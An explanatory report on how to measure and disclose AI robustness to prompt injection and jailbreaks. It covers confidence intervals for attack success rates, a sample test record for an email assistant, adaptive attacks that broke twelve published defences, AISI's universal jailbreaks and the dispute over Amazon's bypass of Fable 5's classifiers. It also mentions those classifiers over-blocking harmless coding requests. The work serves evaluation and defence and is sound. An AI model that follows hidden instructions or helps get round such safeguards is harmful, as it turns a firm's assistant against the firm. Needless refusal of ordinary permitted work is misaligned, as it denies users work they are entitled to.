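If a red team tries 300 injections and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large, or about 1% for 300 attempts.

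If no attacks succeed in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%. With only 30 attempts, it could be about 10%. VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. That is an excellent result, but the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

A stranger can send as many emails as they like. If each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to the rate per attacker, which is the share of attackers who succeed at least once before they run out of time, money or patience. OpenAI's test with adaptive jailbreak attackers comes close to measuring the rate per attacker directly, because for a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help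 in all *n*.

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose two assistants each fail 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of obeying any hidden instruction, while the second always obeys one particular wording in a hundred and ignores the rest. Someone who repeats a single wording 100 times will probably succeed against the first assistant but has only a 1% chance against the second. Once the working wording is posted on a forum, however, anyone can use it to succeed against the second assistant on the first try. A supplier that reports only the 1% failure rate doesn't give customers enough information to distinguish between the two.

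Real results can be far from the formula, as they were for the same Claude Opus 4.6. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would have been practically certain to succeed. The actual success rate with 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others so hard that more attempts achieved little.

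Dependence between trials also makes a test look bigger than it is. If a red team writes 30 attacks and runs ten slightly reworded copies of each, it has 300 trials but may learn little more than it would from 30. If none succeed, the upper bound on the attack success rate could be closer to 10% than 1%. The record should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of trials.

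### A record for the email assistant

The firm has left the calendar tool in version 3.3 switched off until it sees a new test record. The supplier has the version attacked, makes changes, releases the result as version 3.3.1 and has that attacked too. Its record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | 3.3 before hardening and 3.3.1 after; same rented model, by its dated name; hashes attached |
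| Settings | Sending and calendar switched on; no access to payroll |
| Safeguards | Draft filter on; an employee approves attachments |
| Testers | Four people from a security company; the supplier paid them and set the scope; they could read the standing instructions and filter rules |
| Attack budget | Five working days per version; 300 distinct attacks, each run once on a fresh copy |
| Adaptive? | Testers wrote new attacks for each version with its defences in view, but saw no results until the end |
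| Success criterion | A marker phrase from a confidential file leaves the firm in an email or a calendar reply |
| Before hardening (16–20 November 2026) | 54 of 300 succeeded (18%) |
| After hardening (30 November–4 December 2026) | 6 of 300 succeeded (2%) |
| Replay of the 54 earlier successes on 3.3.1 | None succeeded |
| Open findings | 6, all through the text of calendar replies; the head of product security is to fix them by 15 January 2027 |
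| Next test | At any new model, tool or permission, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The replay should not be the headline result, because the supplier had those 54 attacks in front of it when it wrote the fix.

The 2% needs a margin of error. The usual textbook formula works badly for rates near zero, and for 0 successes in 300 it would give a range from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

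(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives about 0.9% to 4.3% for 6 of 300 and about 14% to 23% for 54 of 300, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. The September test of version 3.2, with 4 successes in 200, also came to 2%, but it had fewer trials, so its interval is wider, from 0.8% to 5.0%. Even the interval for 300 trials is likely somewhat too narrow, because the same four people wrote all the attacks and probably have favourite tricks.

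The attestation could then truthfully contain this:

> Between 30 November and 4 December 2026, testers we hired, who knew our defences, ran 300 different hidden-instruction attacks on version 3.3.1 with sending and calendar access switched on. Six succeeded (2%; 95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%), compared with 54 of 300 on version 3.3. All six findings are still open.

"Email Assistant blocks 98% of prompt injections" would use the same number, but the supplier has no evidence for a claim covering all attackers and settings. It would also encourage the firm to treat 2% as the risk of a leak. If a stranger sent 50 independent attacks, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 64%, or between 36% and 89% using the ends of the interval. The supplier could measure the actual figure by giving 20 testers 50 attempts each and counting how many testers succeed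 at least once.

### How two system cards report prompt injection

Frontier developers report their own tests in system cards, and a supplier that rents a model will probably want to quote one. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 dates from June of that year. The Anthropic figures below are the headline figures that Digital Applied (2026) took from page 95 of a 319-page document. Most buyers would come across them through this kind of coverage.

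| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal test: instructions in third-party content. Outside test: coding, tool use and computer use | Coding |
| Attacker | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red; 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | Adaptive attacker |
| Attempts | Internal: rate per query. Gray Swan: 1, 10 and 15 | 200 per scenario |
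| Safeguards | On for Gray Swan; not stated for the internal test | Not stated with the headline figure |
| Attack success rate | Internal: 0.21%. Gray Swan: 8.5% within 15 attempts | 0.41% |
| Comparison | Internal: 3.77% before. Gray Swan: 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

OpenAI's internal result and its result on Gray Swan's attacks differ by a factor of 40, and both may well be right. Some of the difference comes from how attempts are counted, since 15 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The rest probably comes from the attacks themselves, because Gray Swan's set is a selection from its attack competitions. A supplier that wanted to impress customers would quote the internal result, which OpenAI presents as 99.79% robustness, so a careful buyer would ask for the Gray Swan result.

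Anthropic's 0.41% is difficult to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the same attacker would succeed 0.41% of the time.

Ranking the two models by these figures would be a mistake. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but that result helps compare the models only if both companies used the same attacks and number of attempts. OpenAI warns against comparing scores even between its own cards, because it changes its tests and graders over time.

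OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes at the top of its card. One entry corrects some health results after OpenAI found a misconfigured test. Suppliers should keep a similar list, since a record with no corrections is more likely to be neglected than free of errors. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't list the attacks that still work or give a date for the next test.

Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since June, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a new section on prompt injection in the November card. A supplier that has moved to Fable 5.2 should stop quoting the 0.41%. Even an up-to-date card describes a model with the developer's instructions and tools, so the supplier still has to test attacks on the email assistant.

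## What does a good hardening result prove about an AI system?

A good hardening result proves that particular attackers, with a particular budget, mostly failed against one version of a product. The email assistant's supplier can truthfully report that 6 of 300 attacks on version 3.3.1 succeeded, but another team with more time or better ideas might have reported 60. Whether a buyer can infer anything beyond the result itself depends on how good the attackers were. Researchers have studied this by running new attacks on defences with excellent published results.

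### Twelve published defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, many of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers' new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

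The defences' designers had generally tested them against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed an attack, scored the system's response, revised the attack and tried again. They picked the method they expected to work best against each defence, and checked the attacks by hand.

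| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that tell the model what to trust or refuse | 3 | Above 95% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that check what goes into or comes out of the model | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Checks that rely on something the attacker does not know | 2 | 95% for one; the attack got past the other in every case |

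One model with extra training let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test set but 96% of the adaptive ones. Its designers could honestly have put the 2% in an attestation, where it would have looked the same as the email assistant's 2%. The assistant's testers improved on a fixed list by writing new attacks with knowledge of the defences. But they saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from their failures, whereas a stranger who emails the assistant may get a reply each time. A patient stranger's success rate is probably higher than 2%, and the supplier has no evidence of how much higher.

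The 90% figures do not predict how often real attackers will succeed either. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let them see how confident the filter was about each attempt. They tested whether each defence would break, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can beat it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a bank, but a furniture shop may be satisfied with a defence that takes a day of cluster time to break.

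The experiment also gives some idea of how much secrecy helps. Attackers who knew nothing about one defence succeeded against it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who knew exactly how it worked. A supplier that hides its defences from testers will therefore get a somewhat better result, but most attacks on this defence succeeded even when it was secret.

Franco (2026) found a similar split between fixed and adaptive attacks in newer commercial models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Three other AI models voted on each apparent success, which removed many doubtful ones, although all three can still make the same mistake. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Almost all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way failed, and adaptive attacks accounted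 for most of the remaining successes. A supplier that tests either model only with fixed disguises would therefore get a nearly perfect score but learn very little about how well the model resists adaptive attacks.

### Public competitions

Programs still miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents protected by some of the same defences. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against one defence that relied on extra instructions and 178 against another. Even the strictest filter setting let 123 through. In a subset of scenarios that both people and a program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the people in all of them.

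A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% doesn't mean that a typical participant would have succeeded. The crowd's combined result may still be more relevant for a product that thousands of strangers can email.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also held a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, and published the results with Gray Swan. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives what appear to be the competition's totals, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models producing more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model failed some of the time. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and a persistent attacker would probably do better.

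AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* used attacks from the competition to test whether more capable models are harder to attack. It found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Using the latest model is therefore poor evidence of hardening, and the email assistant's supplier needs a test result for the specific model it rents.

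### Every system fails, and safeguards improve

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. When it tests safeguards, its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI found one for every system whose safeguards it tested, though it also reported significant progress in some companies' safeguards.

The first finding is about whether a jailbreak exists, while the progress is in how much work it takes to find one. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort.

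Two systems are too few to show a trend, and AISI chose one of the best-defended kinds of request. It found that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The differences seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences. If the email assistant's supplier quotes a developer's result on biological misuse, the firm learns almost nothing about whether an employee can get the assistant to write scam emails.

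OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a more recent example of both kinds of finding. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, almost the same share as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the figure fell to 10.0%, and then to 0% after OpenAI made further changes.

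AISI's experts also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. The 0% was accurate for the one jailbreak it measured, which OpenAI had already studied, much like the email assistant's perfect score on the replay of 54 old attacks. AISI had help that criminals would lack, as it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the filters labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported before launch, and notes that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

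Expert hours may not remain a good measure of an attacker's cost. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a program can run overnight without paid labour. Ordinary hacking is getting cheaper too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's median run against AISI's simulated company network cost $168. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A hardening result whose attack budget is measured in expert days should be treated the same way once it is a year old.

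### How much a pass should raise a buyer's confidence

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing cannot prove a defence robust. The best evidence testers can give is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. That result should reassure a buyer more if a weak product would rarely have passed the same test.

Let *r* be the buyer's initial estimate of the chance that a product is robust, *a* the chance that a robust product passes, and *b* the chance that a weak one passes. After a pass, the chance that the product is robust is:

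*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all email assistants would withstand a determined attacker. A fixed list of old attacks might pass 99% of the robust assistants and 95% of the weak ones. A pass would then raise the buyer's confidence that an assistant is robust from 50% to 51%. A demanding adaptive test might pass 80% of the robust assistants and 5% of the weak ones. A pass on that test would raise the buyer's confidence from 50% to 94%.

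A buyer will never know *a* and *b* exactly. But most of the 12 defences did very well in their designers' own tests and then failed against stronger attackers, so *b* was clearly high for those tests. The description of the attackers therefore matters as much as the attack success rate. A supplier that reports a 5% success rate for skilled adaptive attackers may have a better product than one that reports 0% on a public test set.

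Passing even a demanding test supports only a limited claim. Four people tested version 3.3.1 of the email assistant for five working days, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who have five months. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks by employees, because the testers only tried instructions hidden in material that the assistant reads.

### If every defence eventually fails

If experts can always break the system, a low attack success rate might only mean that the testers stopped too early. A sceptical buyer might therefore conclude that no hardening result is worth attaching to an attestation.

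A hardening result measures how much an attack costs, which is useful even if someone could still break the system, because most attackers don't have unlimited time and many will move on to an easier target. An attack that takes 7 hours of expert work costs $700 at $100 an hour. Someone who hopes to steal a $200 gift card won't bother, but someone who wants a payroll file might.

The cost per victim can be much lower than the cost of finding the attack. If 500 firms use the same email assistant, an attacker who spends $700 on one working attack and uses it on all of them pays $1.40 per firm. The supplier can limit this by noticing the attack and fixing the weakness before the attack spreads. A hardening result is therefore more useful when the evidence pack also shows how quickly the supplier fixes reported flaws.

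Layering controls helps only if they miss different attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got through even when several filters were combined, and concluded that adding more filters does not solve the problem. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

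A different kind of control, such as denying the assistant access to payroll, can help more. Limiting attempts also helps. At a 2% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the supplier blocks a sender after three attempts, that chance falls to about 6%. The supplier has to recognise the failed attempts, and the attacker can switch to new addresses, but each new address takes some work.

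OpenAI combines safety training, filters, restrictions on suspicious accounts and separate access for verified security professionals. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. That would be a poor result if monitoring were the only control, but it may be acceptable when monitoring is one of several, especially if attackers can lose their accounts after repeated attempts.

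AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can also give defenders time to fix their systems before other developers build equally capable models, some of which will have weak safeguards. The email assistant's supplier can make the same argument on a smaller scale, provided it uses the time to fix the six open findings.

### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models were withdrawn for 19 days because of a jailbreak report. Anthropic had released them on 9 June, and both used the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests.

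Anthropic had much more evidence for its safeguards than most suppliers could offer. SC Media reports that automated attackers, which could take up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked them, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

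Researchers at Amazon then got past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, described its findings to officials on 11 June as a threat to national security. The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

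Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed its importance. In its first statement, it described the vulnerabilities it had seen demonstrated as minor and already known. It later found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also said it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's technique got responses to requests within this margin but did not reach any of Fable 5's more dangerous abilities.

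ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's wider objection that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. Moussouris thought Amazon had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders need AI to answer. A source familiar with the government's thinking disagreed, saying Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

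Amazon's finding was consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it would have disproved a claim that Fable 5 never helps anyone find vulnerabilities. Much of the dispute was about which of these the safeguards were supposed to guarantee. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of the uses its classifiers are and are not meant to block. A supplier should publish a list like this with its first test results, because outsiders can't tell how serious a bypass is without knowing what the safeguard was meant to do.

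Anthropic also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of such jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0. Amazon's technique would probably score 0 on Anthropic's evidence, although a developer has an interest in low scores for its own model. The email assistant's supplier would need to change the scale before using it, because a successful prompt injection gives an attacker access to a firm's files, whatever other tools the attacker has.

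The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Like a replay of old attacks, this result shows only that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their findings would be valuable independent evidence if the public could read them, but the administration reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Buyers therefore have only Anthropic's account of the findings.

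The June results apply less and less to the models customers now use. Anthropic allows some vulnerability discovery with Fable 5.1 that it blocked with Fable 5, so testers might count the same response as a jailbreak in Fable 5 and as normal behaviour in Fable 5.1. Anthropic also lists ordinary fraud and scams as outside the scope of the hacking classifiers. If the email assistant ran on Fable 5, the thousands of hours of testing would not show whether an employee could make it write a scam email.

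Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's headline figures for coding, prompt injection succeeded about five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. A supplier that rents Fable 5 should therefore record which model answered each attack in its tests.

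## What security evidence do AI developers disclose now?

The email assistant's supplier rents its model, so part of the supplier's evidence pack depends on what the model's developer makes public. Several research groups have read and scored the leading developers' publications, and found that developers often publish policies and summary test results but rarely evidence that their safeguards are good enough. Developers reveal so little about how they protect model weights that outsiders mostly cannot judge those protections.

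Like Chung and Badhe's ratings of public documentation, these scores measure disclosure and not security itself.

### Proof that safeguards are good enough

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, usually called safety frameworks. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish these frameworks. Six others, including Mistral, made the same promise but had not published one. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0%, for something the framework never mentions, to 100%. The median overall score was 18%.

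One criterion is whether the company has shown in advance that its safeguards against misuse will be sufficient, which is close to what a relying party would want to know. The paper's example is a company that aims for 99.9% jailbreak resistance and cites experiments showing that a stated amount of safety training would achieve it. No company scored above 25%.

| Company | Overall score | Proof that misuse safeguards suffice | Proof that security against model theft suffices |
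|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 10% |

Anthropic's entry is an example of a 25% score. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which required red teaming before Anthropic released a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The red teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. The researchers gave some credit for this commitment to test, but withheld the rest because the policy contained no evidence that the planned safeguards would pass and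 left Anthropic to decide later what would be sufficient.

The policy deliberately did not specify the hours of red teaming, the testers' access or the pass mark. Anthropic explained that a sensible pass mark would depend on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. This is a fair point, but Anthropic could have published a different pass mark for each level of monitoring. Without a published pass mark, an outsider who sees a later test result cannot tell whether the model passed.

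None of the other companies scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Proof that safeguards suffice has little effect on the overall scores. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 25% for proof that its misuse safeguards suffice and 50% for describing them precisely. Weighted at 40% and 60% respectively, these gave 40% for misuse safeguards as a whole. After the later weighting, the proof counts for only 1.75% of the overall score (0.40 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25). G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with no proof, helped by its risk committee and its promise of annual external audits. The paper discloses that SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework.

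Companies also cannot score well just by copying each other's best practices. One that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54% overall and only 25% for proof that its misuse safeguards are sufficient.

That 25% reflects only Anthropic's framework, not all the evidence the company has published. The researchers gave no credit for test results in system cards because they reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a card may describe only what the company did once. The criterion is also demanding because a company must provide proof before it has built the model that needs protecting, although it could cite results from its current model.

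The scores may also be too generous because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, without judging whether the process was any good. A company could probably earn marks for 99.9% jailbreak resistance against a weak, fixed list of attacks.

When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the researchers re-scored the affected criteria. Anthropic released the third version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had ended, so its scores describe an earlier version.

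#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It would connect the threat model and test results to the developer's decision to release a model.

The 12 frameworks contain only parts of such an argument. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for justifying why the protection it planned at each capability level would be enough. For example, it recommended much stronger security for models able to speed up AI research, because someone who stole one could use it to build more powerful models. OpenAI and Meta mentioned safety cases or a similar approach but did not show that their thresholds were set correctly. Half the companies scored 10% or less.

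Some frameworks also compare the company's risk with its competitors' instead of with a fixed limit. The version of Anthropic's policy that the researchers scored allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Another company's weaker security does not help a customer whose data is at risk, even if that reasoning is correct.

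### The protection of model weights

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies on what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

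The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for weight security was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments. The researchers looked for cybersecurity practices that protect the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies showed none of these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two, and only Anthropic mentioned an insider-threat programme. By contrast, all 16 reported what their models could do.

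The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9% for weight security, which appears to be a mistake. If three companies scored 67%, eleven scored zero and the other two scored at most 33%, the average cannot be higher than 17%.

A company could score zero for weight security because it protects its weights badly, or because it protects them well but doesn't disclose this. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security. Some signatories may also have scored zero because they develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

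Companies have much less reason to keep bug bounties secret than insider-threat programmes, which can work well without outsiders knowing about them. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Companies scored an average of 34% on the commitment on outside reporting, and eight scored zero. A bounty that researchers cannot find will not attract reports, so a zero here is better evidence that the practice itself is missing.

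High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies whose models produced neither passed automatically.

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 had also signed the 2023 commitments. Two of them, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on weight security. Wang and colleagues argue that the main design flaw in the 2023 commitments was that nobody had to monitor what the companies did or tell the public about it. They suggest that, six months after making such commitments, companies could publish a report on what they did about each one. For the new accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

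Some newer documents contain more detail. Stelling and colleagues found nearly three pages on security in Amazon's framework, including its encryption standards. Amazon got the highest score for proof in this area because it uses mathematical proofs to check some critical components and automatically rejects code changes that fail these checks. But it did not show that its measures as a whole would meet its stated goal. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", a claim as hard to disprove as the email assistant supplier's original "in line with industry practice".

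Outsiders still cannot compare AI companies on security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, does not assess investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, even though California's disclosure rule already applied. If the email assistant's supplier rented its model from Amazon, the supplier could attach three informative pages to its attestation, but they would not show whether the controls were working that month.

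### Test results and outside review

Developers disclose more about their tests than about the security of model weights, though what they disclose about tests is mostly the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The score covers far more than security, including training data and a model's effects on society, so the fall does not show that companies disclosed less about security.

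The index found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but that outsiders have trouble reproducing the results. Companies rarely involve third parties and reveal little about their methods, so a buyer may see an attack success rate without the attack budget or the success criterion. The index suggests that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

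*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found ample information about what AI agents such as the email assistant could do, but limited information about safety and risk management. The researchers corresponded with developers as well as reading public documents, so they were less likely to overlook something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents and has separate categories for evaluation and safety. It concentrates on widely used products, so a firm buying from a small supplier would probably not find its assistant there.

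#### How independent the testers are

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts review the evidence and give letter grades. In the risk assessment category, which includes external testing and bug bounties, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade of C+, and four companies failed.

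The experts found that almost no company gets truly independent review of its safety evaluations. They were concerned, among other things, that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay their external testers. Payment alone is a weak objection, because companies normally pay their auditors too. It matters more whether the testers can publish an unfavourable result, and some companies disclose little about that. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

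Timing also affects how useful external tests are. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its external testing took place relative to its own use of the model, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The experts reasonably criticised this, but companies that disclosed nothing about their timing avoided that specific criticism, even though some may have done worse.

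The Future of Life Institute also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the index began that xAI had not replied. The institute cannot verify the answers and has to assume they are true, so a survey reply is much like a self-attestation without supporting evidence.

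#### Comparing the scores

The institute's overall grade is a poor security rating for buyers because its indicators also include whistleblowing policies, military use, and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Small differences in the grades mean little, since the institute's table gives OpenAI a C overall and its text gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the C.

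Rankings also depend on which documents the researchers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, but the institute's broader index also covers work such as safety research and testing.

These studies share some people, methods and evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent teams would be. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the safety frameworks part of its index, although the institute's own experts do the grading. Kevin Klyman worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and Wang and colleagues based their method on an earlier edition of that index.

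### Which kinds of evidence are public

| Kind of evidence | How often developers publish it | What an outsider still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and safety frameworks | Often, though four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* have no framework | Whether staff follow them |
| Summary test results | Often | How hard the testers tried, and whether anyone could repeat the test |
| Threat models | Seldom; in their frameworks, only Meta and xAI set out concrete scenarios or the steps leading to harm | Which routes the developer missed or left out |
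| Numerical pass marks for safeguards | None of the 12 frameworks sets a clear one | Whether a published result is good enough |
| Promises of outside checks on misuse safeguards | Seldom; only OpenAI and G42 describe a process, and both leave it optional | Whether a check will take place |
| Open findings and penetration test reports | Nobody has counted | How many known weaknesses remain |
| Access lists, logs and live settings | Not visible from outside | Whether the controls are working today |

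The threat scenarios that AI developers publish are of limited use to the email assistant's supplier. Meta describes a model that carries out a complete attack on a well-defended company network, and xAI lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. These scenarios cover people using a model to harm others, but not a stranger using a hidden instruction to make a firm's own assistant act against the firm.

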